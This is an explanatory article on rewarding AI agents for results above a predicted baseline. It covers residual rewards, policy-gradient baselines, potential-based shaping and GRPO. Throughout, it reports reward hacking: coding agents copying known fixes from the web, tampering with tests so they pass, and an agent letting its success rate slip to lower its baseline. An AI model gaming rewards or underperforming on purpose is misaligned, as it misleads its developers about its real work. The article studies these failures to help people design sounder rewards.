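# Rewarding AI agents for outcomes above a predicted baseline, and how such rewards can be gamed

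## Rewarding an outcome against an expectation

Anyone who sets rewards, such as an employer, a health insurer or an AI developer, can tie them to the result an agent achieves or to the amount by which that result beats a prediction. An agent here is a person, firm, hospital or computer program that chooses among actions and whose reward depends on what follows. For example, an education ministry can pay a school for its pupils' marks, or for how far those marks exceed a prediction based on the same pupils' earlier marks. Rewarding the amount above a prediction, rather than the result itself, changes which actions earn the largest reward and which kinds of cheating increase it.

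### Reward and policy

A *reward* is a number, in money or points, that an agent receives for its actions or their results. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A hospital's policy is partly written down and partly habit. A language model is a program that reads and produces text, and its policy is the model itself, because the model determines the next step in each situation.

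Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the relation between the two in symbols. For each policy $\pi$, the environment fixes the probability $\rho(o \mid \pi)$ of each outcome $o$, and a reward function gives each outcome a number $r(o)$. A capable agent settles on the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the rewards weighted by their probabilities:

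$$\sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\, r(o)$$

People find such a policy by working out which actions lead to reward. AI systems mostly find one through *reinforcement learning*, in which the system makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts it after each round so that the steps that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody has to know how to do the task, only how to recognise when it is done. Marklund and colleagues see this as the great promise of outcome rewards, since a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing the cure. The alternative is to judge the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people, but then somebody has to know which actions are right.

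Software repair suits the method well. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the agent a program's source code from some past date and a description of a fault, but keeps hidden a set of tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The agent edits the code, a machine runs the tests, and the result is the reward. No human judge takes part, so a developer can repeat this on a very large scale.

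### Gaming and Goodhart's law

The developer wants a correct repair, and passing the tests only approximates that. *Gaming* means raising the reward without doing more of what its designer meant to encourage. AI researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. A standard example appears in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The designers of a simulated robot arm wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the description of the task, not to the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. Training strengthens any behavior that earns reward, whether or not it accomplishes the task.

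This observation is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from a 1997 paper on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Test results track the quality of a repair less well when an agent is looking for anything that makes the tests pass than when a programmer is trying to fix the code.

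In a recent study from the software company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, a standard set of tasks built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. Jain had a second AI system read 731 of the model's attempts, without telling it which had passed, and separate the fixes the model worked out from those it copied. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had submitted the existing fix after finding it, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell to 73.0%.

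Copied repairs make up more than half of all the tasks in the set (63% of 87.1%), yet closing the routes lowered the model's score by only 14 points. Apparently the model could have repaired most of those faults unaided but looked up the answer anyway.

The same thing happens during training, although a test-set score is not itself a training reward. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's models, midway through reinforcement learning, gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its score reached about 64%, which would have put it above much larger and more mature models. No other test set showed the jump, and the developers traced it to an exploit. Some evidence also suggests that training on rewards teaches models to use exploits. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was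 tuned by reinforcement learning, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, compares this with 0.6% for its sibling DeepSeek-V3. The survey calls the comparison suggestive, which seems right for a single pair of models.

How often a system games its reward depends heavily on the system and the setting. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that averages cheating by 20 models over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on that benchmark as of December 2026, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cites 62.8% from the same tracker for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The setting can matter as much. Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks in a sealed environment that contained no answer to find. Nearly all of them looked for one, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, although it copied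 freely in Cursor's runs, where agents had access to the open web. Gui's agents had no network and could only read the code. Jain adds that models tried to game the reward more often when their instructions told them to keep working without stopping.

Gaming also makes the measurement unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

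### What a baseline is for

Sealing the environment keeps agents from copying answers. But a *raw outcome reward* creates other perverse incentives, even when the tests are perfect and nobody can reach the answers. This reward equals the measured result, with nothing subtracted.

An agent rewarded for raw outcomes has an incentive to choose easy tasks. If every repaired fault counts the same, whether or not the repair took skill, the agent does best to repair the easy ones and leave the rest. Similarly, a surgeon who is paid by survival rate and can decline patients has an incentive to turn away the riskiest ones.

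Raw rewards also reflect luck. A delivery firm whose contract rewards punctuality earns more in a mild winter, even if it drives no better. This wastes money and misleads an agent that learns from its rewards, because the agent will credit the extra reward to whatever it happened to be doing.

A reward can also give an agent credit for what would have happened anyway. Suppose a maintenance program earns a point for every fault that disappears from a list, and a scheduled update would have removed half of them overnight. The program earns more points by rushing to fix those faults before the update arrives, but its owner doesn't benefit from those fixes.

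In each case the reward includes something that the agent did not contribute. The remedy is to estimate that part and take it away. A *baseline* is the predicted or reference result against which one compares the actual result, and a *residual reward* is the measured result minus the baseline:

$$r = y - b$$

Here $y$ is the measured result, $b$ the baseline and $r$ the reward. If $b$ is high for easy tasks, the agent has no reason to prefer them. If $b$ rises in mild winters, the delivery firm gains nothing from the weather. If $b$ includes the faults that the update would have removed, the maintenance program gains nothing by fixing them first.

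All of this assumes that $b$ is correct. The *baseline error* is the difference between the baseline used and the result one should have expected, and it shifts the reward by the same amount. If the baseline is ten points too low, the reward is ten points too high.

### A sound decision with an unlucky result

A baseline removes only the luck that it can account for. If it is based on other delivery firms' results, it can adjust for weather that affects every firm, but not for a fallen tree that delays one van. *Expected-value scoring* goes further by ignoring the result and scoring a decision by the value that one could reasonably have expected from it at the time.

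Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers detects early signs of wear on a disk. It can move the data to a new disk overnight, with a 90% chance of gaining the company 100 points and a 10% chance of losing it 100. The expected value of moving the data is $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 100 = 80$ points. Leaving the disk alone is worth 20 on average, so moving the data is the better choice. The company's baseline is 50, the average result in similar past situations.

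| What happens after the agent moves the data | Raw outcome reward | Residual reward | Expected-value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move succeeds | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| The move fails | −100 | −150 | 80 |

On the unlucky night, both the raw and the residual reward penalize a good decision, and the residual penalty is larger. An agent that learned from that night alone would learn to leave worn disks in place. Over many nights, failures occur about as often as expected and the residual reward averages 30, so the agent learns that the decision was good. A hospital board judging one difficult operation, or a government judging one response to an epidemic, cannot average over many outcomes.

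Expected-value scoring gives the move the same score each time, but someone has to know that the move succeeds nine times in ten, and to have learned this without help from an agent with an interest in the answer. Scoring by measured results requires no such estimate, which is a large part of its appeal.

### An agent that chooses which faults to repair

This invented example compares the effects of different baselines. A company uses several AI agents to repair a long list of software faults. One agent may choose which faults it takes, and the others work on the rest. A successful repair counts as 1 and a failed one as 0. The chances of success are as follows.

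| | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| The average agent | 90% | 30% |
| This agent | 90% | 50% |

This agent is no better than any other on easy faults, so the company loses nothing if a different agent takes them. On hard faults it succeeds 50 times out of 100, while the average agent succeeds 30 times. The company would therefore like it to take the hard faults, but a raw outcome reward gives it an average of 0.9 for an easy fault and 0.5 for a hard one.

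This simplified case assumes that every attempt takes equally long, that all faults are equally worth repairing, that the tests can't be gamed, and that the company can tell an easy fault from a hard one before anyone has tried it. The last assumption is the least realistic. Gui, who needed hard tasks for training, ran a model repeatedly on each task and kept the tasks where the reward varied most between runs. This method measures difficulty only after the attempts, and the result depends on the model that made them.

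### Where a baseline comes from

The company in the example could obtain its baseline in several ways, and each has counterparts in how people pay firms, schools and employees.

- It can predict the result from the difficulty of the case, using features of the fault such as its type and the size of the program around it.
- It can take the agent's own past, for instance its success rate over the previous three months.
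- It can use the results of other agents that worked on similar faults in the same period.
- It can ask the agent to announce in advance how many faults it will repair.
- It can use an expectation that the agent itself has learned from experience, as many reinforcement learning systems do when they estimate the reward still to come.
- It can estimate a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the faults if the agent had done nothing or had followed some default policy.

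With any of these, the reward can rise through a higher $y$ or a lower $b$. *Baseline manipulation* is gaming the reward by changing the baseline rather than the result. An agent that lets its success rate slip for three months so that it can beat the lowered baseline in the fourth has manipulated its baseline. No hidden test would catch this, because every repair it did hand in was genuine.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the description of its own task. They were thinking of more dramatic failures, such as an AI system taking over the computer that holds its reward. A baseline can break the assumption in a more ordinary way, because a company often calculates it from records that the agent's own work produced.

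## What subtracting a baseline changes and what it does not

Subtracting a baseline changes an agent's best choice only if the agent's choices affect the baseline. If the baseline is the same whatever the agent does, the subtraction lowers every possible reward by the same amount, and the action that earned the most before still earns the most.

### The same baseline for every action

Suppose the company has already assigned the agent a hard fault with a baseline of 0.3. The agent can rewrite the faulty function, which works 50% of the time, or add a workaround, which works 40% of the time. The raw outcome reward averages 0.5 for rewriting and 0.4 for the workaround. Subtracting the baseline gives average residual rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, so rewriting is still better by 0.1.

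To prove this in general, take any two actions $a$ and $a'$ open to the agent in the same situation, and write $E[y \mid a]$ for the average result of taking $a$. The two actions' average residual rewards differ by

$$E[y-b \mid a]-E[y-b \mid a']=\big(E[y \mid a]-E[y \mid a']\big)-\big(E[b \mid a]-E[b \mid a']\big)$$

If the action has no effect on the baseline, the last bracket is zero. Subtracting the baseline then leaves the gap between the two actions unchanged, so the action that maximizes $E[y-b]$ also maximizes $E[y]$.

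The baseline doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold. With a baseline of 0.9, which is far too high, rewriting averages −0.4 and the workaround −0.5, so rewriting is still better by 0.1. The baseline can also vary from fault to fault, or at random, as long as the agent's action doesn't influence it. But the proof assumes that the agent wants the highest average reward and that it has to take one of the available actions.

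### Baselines inside a learning algorithm

An AI system in training usually doesn't compare averages like this. A *policy gradient* method of reinforcement learning adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by estimating the direction in which a small change to them would raise the average reward fastest. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $J$ for the average reward. The direction is

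$$\nabla_\theta J = E\big[\,y\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, in proportion to the reward that followed the action.

Replacing $y$ with $y - b(s)$, where the baseline depends on the situation but not on the action, subtracts an extra term from this average. The extra term turns out to be zero:

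$$E\big[\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot change their sum. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) proves the same result for language models, where the situation is a question and the action is the complete answer.

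Developers subtract a baseline anyway because it makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. Suppose an agent picks between two methods with equal probability, and method A always earns 101 points while method B always earns 99. One parameter controls the choice, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 after A and −0.5 after B. Without a baseline, each attempt with A pushes the parameter 50.5 units toward A, and each attempt with B pushes it 49.5 units toward B. The average push is 0.5 units toward A, but the individual pushes are so much larger that it takes about 10,000 attempts for the average to stand out. With a baseline of 100, A earns 1 and B earns −1, so every attempt pushes the parameter 0.5 units toward A.

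*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a well-chosen baseline adds no bias to the estimate and can greatly reduce its variance, or how widely it scatters. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the usual choice, a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward expected from a given situation. Subtracting it from the expected reward of an action gives the action's *advantage*, the amount by which the action beats the policy's average in that situation. Another possible baseline is the average score of the model's other answers to the same question.

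Practical systems sometimes break the conditions of the proof. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained a language model to answer medical questions and computed the baseline from the model's internal representation of the answer it had just written, so the baseline depended on the action. If such a baseline predicted the reward of every answer perfectly, good and bad answers would all have a residual of zero and the model would learn nothing.

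The answers used in training often come from a slightly different version of the model, so developers weight each answer by how much more likely the current version is to write it. They also cap these weights so that a few huge ones don't outweigh the rest. Han and Hu point out that with capped weights, the extra term from the baseline no longer averages to zero, so adding the same constant to every reward changes what the model learns.

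### A flawed measure stays just as exploitable

Subtracting a baseline leaves the gain from cheating unchanged, just as it does the gain from honest work. Suppose an agent can either repair a hard fault honestly, which works half the time, or tamper with the tests so that they always pass. Cheating raises its measured success rate from 0.5 to 1, so its average reward rises by 0.5 under a raw outcome reward. With a baseline of 0.3, its average residual reward rises from 0.2 to 0.7, also a gain of 0.5.

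Raising the baseline once cheated results have entered the company's records does not help either. At a baseline of 1, the cheating agent earns 0 and the honest agent earns −0.5, so cheating still earns 0.5 more.

To make cheating less attractive, the company has to change the measured result. Tarek and Beheshti did this for two tricks: giving an answer with no reasoning in the section meant for reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside that section. They subtracted a penalty for each trick from the reward, and report that this reduced reward hacking. Their training also used a baseline, but only to make learning more stable.

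### Choosing between tasks

The proof no longer applies when the agent chooses its own tasks. In the software company's example, easy faults have a baseline of 0.9 and hard faults a baseline of 0.3, so the agent also picks the baseline when it picks a fault.

| Reward | Easy fault | Hard fault | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outcome | 0.9 | 0.5 | Easy |
| Residual, with correct baselines | 0 | 0.2 | Hard |
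| Residual, with 0.6 predicted for the easy fault | 0.3 | 0.2 | Easy |

With correct baselines, the agent chooses the hard fault, as the company wants. Suppose there is one hard fault and one easy fault, and a second, average agent takes whichever is left. If the first agent takes the hard fault, the two agents complete 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 repairs on average. If it takes the easy one, they complete 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.

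The last row of the table shows the effect of a baseline error. The agent repairs easy faults no better than anyone else, but it looks much better when the predictor predicts only 60% success, so it goes back to the easy faults. Any underestimate of more than 0.2 is enough to cause this. The company then rewards skill that the agent hasn't shown and loses 0.2 repairs on every pair of faults.

The errors don't need to be systematic either. A predictor could give 0.6 to a quarter of the easy faults and 1 to the rest. Its average prediction would be 0.9, the same as the average result, so comparing the averages would find nothing wrong. But the agent can take only faults from the underrated quarter and earn 0.3 on each, on average. Training can lead the agent to do this even if it doesn't understand the predictor. The same problem arises when a health insurer adjusts a surgeon's survival rate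 for the patients' risk and the surgeon can tell which patients are healthier than their records suggest.

Residual rewards also change which repairs an agent gains most by faking. An agent that can make any test pass earns 1 on every fault under a raw outcome reward, so it has no reason to prefer hard faults to easy ones. Under a residual reward with correct baselines, it earns 0.1 for faking an easy repair and 0.7 for faking a hard one. It will therefore seek out the hard faults, where a false success harms the company most.

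### When the residual is the right target

A residual reward leads to the right choice of task if the baseline equals what would have happened without the agent. In the example, an average agent would have taken any fault this agent left. The baseline of 0.9 for an easy fault is therefore both the usual success rate and the result the company would have had anyway, so the agent contributes nothing by taking it.

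Now suppose that the other agents are busy and any fault this agent leaves will go unrepaired. The agent then contributes 0.9 repairs by taking an easy fault and 0.5 by taking a hard one, so the company should want it to take the easy one. The raw outcome reward now gives the right incentive, and the residual reward gives the wrong one even though its predictions of difficulty are still correct.

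Many real cases fall in between. If another agent would have reached the fault with probability $q$, this agent contributes $0.9 - 0.9q$ by taking an easy fault and $0.5 - 0.3q$ by taking a hard one. The two contributions are equal when $q$ is two-thirds. Below that, the company does better if the agent takes easy faults.

When a baseline reflects only the difficulty of a task, subtracting it from the outcome measures the agent's skill relative to others. A company may want to know this when deciding which agent to keep. To direct the agent's work, the company also needs to know who else would have done that work.

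### Refusing tasks

An agent that can refuse tasks has another way to choose its baseline. Suppose refusing gives a reward of 0. If the raw outcome reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, no attempt has a negative expected reward, so an agent with no penalty for effort accepts every task. Under a residual reward, it refuses any task on which its chance of success is below the baseline.

Sometimes the refusal is useful. A weaker agent that repairs 20% of hard faults has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for each one it attempts. If it refuses, a better agent can take the fault, but if no other agent is free, the company loses a 20% chance of a repair.

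Baseline errors also cause refusals. If the predictor predicts a 0.6 success rate on hard faults, the stronger agent, which repairs half of them, expects a reward of −0.1 and refuses them, even though it repairs them better than the other agents do. An agent that can choose its tasks therefore favors those whose baselines are too low and avoids those whose baselines are too high.

The company can prevent this by counting a refused fault as a failure and still subtracting the baseline. Refusing the overrated hard fault then earns −0.6, while attempting it earns −0.1 on average, so the agent attempts it. This works because the baseline again applies whatever the agent does. But it also removes the useful refusals, since the weak agent now attempts faults it should leave to a better one.

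A fixed bonus for each accepted fault has a milder effect. A bonus slightly above 0.1 would lead the stronger agent to accept the overrated hard faults again, but it would also lead the weaker agent to accept hard faults with a correct baseline again.

### Paying only for positive residuals

Employers seldom make staff pay money back after a bad year. A bonus for beating a target usually falls to zero when the employee misses the target, and no further. The reward is then

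$$r=\max(0,\; y-b)$$

With this change, the proof's guarantee no longer holds. The baseline may still be the same for every action, but once a result is below the baseline, a worse result no longer lowers the reward.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and an agent can choose between a certain result of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The certain result is better, because the gamble averages 0.4. A full residual reward preserves this order, giving 0 for the certain result and an average of −0.1 for the gamble. A one-sided reward, which counts shortfalls as 0, reverses the order, because the certain result still gets 0 while the gamble gets 0.5 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.2.

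A higher baseline can make the distortion worse. With a baseline of 0.8, a certain result of 0.8 earns nothing, while a gamble with a 10% chance of a result of 1 earns 0.02 on average. The agent prefers the gamble even though its average result is one-eighth as good.

One-sided rewards also let an agent gain by shifting results from one month to another. With a baseline of 0.5 per month, an agent that achieves 0.5 in each of two months gets no reward. If it holds back all its finished work until the second month, its results are 0 and 1, and it gets a reward of 0.5 for the same work.

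An early reinforcement learning experiment, reported by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in 1998, failed in much the same way. They tried to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal.

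Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this kind of bonus on an agent that had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a gap in a wall or a line of lava, seeing only nearby squares. The agent received a bonus for each step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for steps that increased it. It did not learn the task in any of the 20 training runs with this bonus. In almost every test, the trained agents went around in loops. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two neighboring squares was worth about 2 points, even after discounting later rewards, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was at most 1 point.

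### Potential-based reward shaping

The bicycle's designers had a sensible reason to reward progress. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it even once, and a reward for progress gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Researchers call such an addition *reward shaping*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add one without changing which policy is best.

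The designer first gives every state $s$, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its *potential*. It might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. For each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that multiplies the agent's reward once for each step of delay. The potential of the old state acts as a baseline for the new one, so the agent gains by moving to a better state and loses by moving to a worse one.

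Klassen illustrates the difference with a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points, where each step subtracts 1 point. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the round trip gains 1 point. The agent does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead assigns the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewards the change in potential, a step forward still adds 3 points but a step back subtracts 3. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as with no added reward.

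The same cancellation happens on any path. Over $T$ steps, from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in the middle of the path appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states, so this is called a telescoping sum. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on where the agent started.

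Over a complete attempt, then, potential-based shaping amounts to subtracting one fixed baseline, so the invariance proved earlier applies. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, explicitly treats the leftover starting potential as part of the policy-gradient baseline.

Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the limits of the theorem. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, no other extra reward for moving between states is safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about the environment can sometimes use other forms. In tasks that end, the guarantee can fail if the final states have different potentials, because the agent may aim for the ending with the highest potential instead of the one with the highest reward.

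The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly or safely an agent finds it. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar put their straight-line distance into the potential-based form, 17 of 20 runs learned the task to some degree, while none did with the one-sided bonus. But early in training, the agents died in the lava in 53% of attempts, compared with 23% without shaping. Ordinary squares had a negative potential based on their distance from the goal, while every final state, including lava, had a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore immediately earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, but an agent at the start of training hadn't yet learned that.

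A potential based on the shortest open path, which took walls and lava into account, worked better on the lava task. With the wider of two fields of view, the success rate averaged 0.84 over training, compared with 0.56 without shaping. On the wall task with the narrower view, however, 3 of 10 runs with this potential never learned, although all 10 unshaped runs did. The researchers tested one explanation and found that it could not fully account for these failures.

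Shaping also preserves the flaws of the original reward. If tampering with the tests is the best policy under the raw outcome reward, it is still the best policy after a designer adds potential-based rewards for progress.

Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) describes rewards for long computer tasks in which most attempts fail, so rewarding only success would give an agent little to learn from. Its rewards are differences in potential, but a failed attempt keeps credit for its progress. Any successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one. However, the agent now has a reason to prefer failures rated closer to success by the potential, so the potential's accuracy matters.

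*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines reward programs written by language models. These programs do not have to follow the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. A bonus repeated at every step can reward an agent for delaying the end of its task. Giving the bonus only once, at a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

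## Baselines in the training of language models

When a language model trains on questions with checkable answers, the baseline usually comes from its other answers to the same question. Shao and colleagues introduced the standard method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in 2024. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that older methods train a second network as a value function, which takes a lot of computing power when the model is large. GRPO avoids this by using the average of a few rewards.

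### Group-relative training

A round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, commonly 8 or 16.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean.
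4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

If $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mu$ the group's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the estimated advantage of the answer is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the software company trains its repair agent on a hard fault and the agent makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, while one tampers with the tests and passes. The mean reward is 0.125, so before division the tampering has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has one of −0.125. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33, and dividing by it gives 2.65 and −0.38. The update therefore makes tampering more likely. If the honest attempts keep failing, later rounds look like this:

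| Attempts that tamper | Advantage of tampering | After division | Advantage of an honest failure | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

When all eight attempts tamper, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so training on this fault neither strengthens nor removes the exploit. Repairing the tests at that point may not help, because if all eight attempts still tamper and now fail, the rewards are equal again and the agent learns nothing from the fault until an attempt succeeds in another way. Until then, only outside influences, such as updates from other questions or a penalty for drifting away from the original model, can make tampering less likely.

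The group mean can't separate honest successes from dishonest ones either. If four attempts repair the fault and four tamper with the tests, all eight earn a reward of 1 and have an advantage of zero.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to the measured success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards these groups and samples replacements. This makes training more efficient, but it doesn't undo an exploit that already dominates the model's answers.

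A model can also get stuck because it never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model star-shaped networks with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the route from the center to a given end point. The model never found a route, so it learned nothing from training with a variant of GRPO. When they mixed in an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of five points each, the model eventually learned to solve the large ones.

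### The dispute over the division step

The group mean breaks a condition of the earlier proof about baselines, because each answer's own reward is part of its baseline. This is harmless. Bay and Yearick show that leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline multiplies every advantage in the group by the same constant, $G/(G-1)$. In the example, the other seven attempts average 0, so the tampering attempt would have an advantage of 1 instead of 0.875.

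Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model learns. Within one question, it multiplies all the advantages by the same number, so a better answer still has a higher advantage than a worse one. But that number differs between questions. Liu and colleagues point out that questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong have a small standard deviation, so the division gives them extra weight, which they call a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that the formula puts the most emphasis on these questions, when the model has more to learn from those it gets right half the time.

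This is true of the one unusual answer in a lopsided group, but not of the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. These values are 0.5 and 0.25 for an evenly split group of eight, and 0.33 and 0.11 for a group split seven to one. The evenly split group therefore has 2.3 times the effect of the lopsided one without the division, and 1.5 times with it. Across the mathematics problems, dividing by $\sigma$ raises the very easy and very hard problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%.

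Some developers may want the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation stalled. But the extra weight also reinforces exploits. When one attempt in eight tampers with the tests, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 makes the update toward tampering three times as large. A lone success on a hard question is also more likely to be fake, because honest successes there are rare and, as in Gui's experiment, models may look for leaked answers mostly on hard tasks.

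Liu and colleagues also object to a second division in GRPO. The algorithm divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that the model writes. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which observers had taken for a sign of better reasoning. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In their experiments, it kept wrong answers from growing ever longer and did not hurt the model's reasoning performance.

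### Baselines from reference answers

When a program cannot check the quality of an answer, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful, developers train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate the answer, and use its scores as the reward. A model in training can exploit errors in these scores, for instance by writing longer answers if the reward model gives long answers scores that are too high.

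Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtracted a baseline from these scores. Before reinforcement learning began, they had the original model write several answers to each training question and stored the reward model's scores for them. During training, the reward for each new answer was its score minus the mean of the stored scores for the same question.

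They tested this on Llama 7B, using *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), an older method that trains a value function. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of one trained on the unmodified scores, and three people decided the cases where GPT-4's verdicts were tied or inconsistent. On requests that tested harmlessness, the contrastive version won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%. On a separate safety dataset, it won 36.7% and lost 30.6%.

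Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction also makes training less sensitive to the reward model's mistakes. However, the stored answers don't change during training, so each question's baseline is fixed, and any exploit still raises the reward by as much as it would without the subtraction. The improvement must therefore come from how the model learns, for example through less noisy updates.

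A later method, *Preference as Reward* or PAR, also puts a limit on the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer, $s_{\text{ref}}$, from the score of the new answer, $s$, and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that never leaves the range from 0 to 1:

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-s_{\text{ref}})}}$$

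An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. An answer 2 points better earns 0.88, and one 10 points better earns 0.99995. The reward can be read as the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to the reference. By default, PAR averages the reward over ten reference answers, although one worked about as well.

### What centering does and what bounding does

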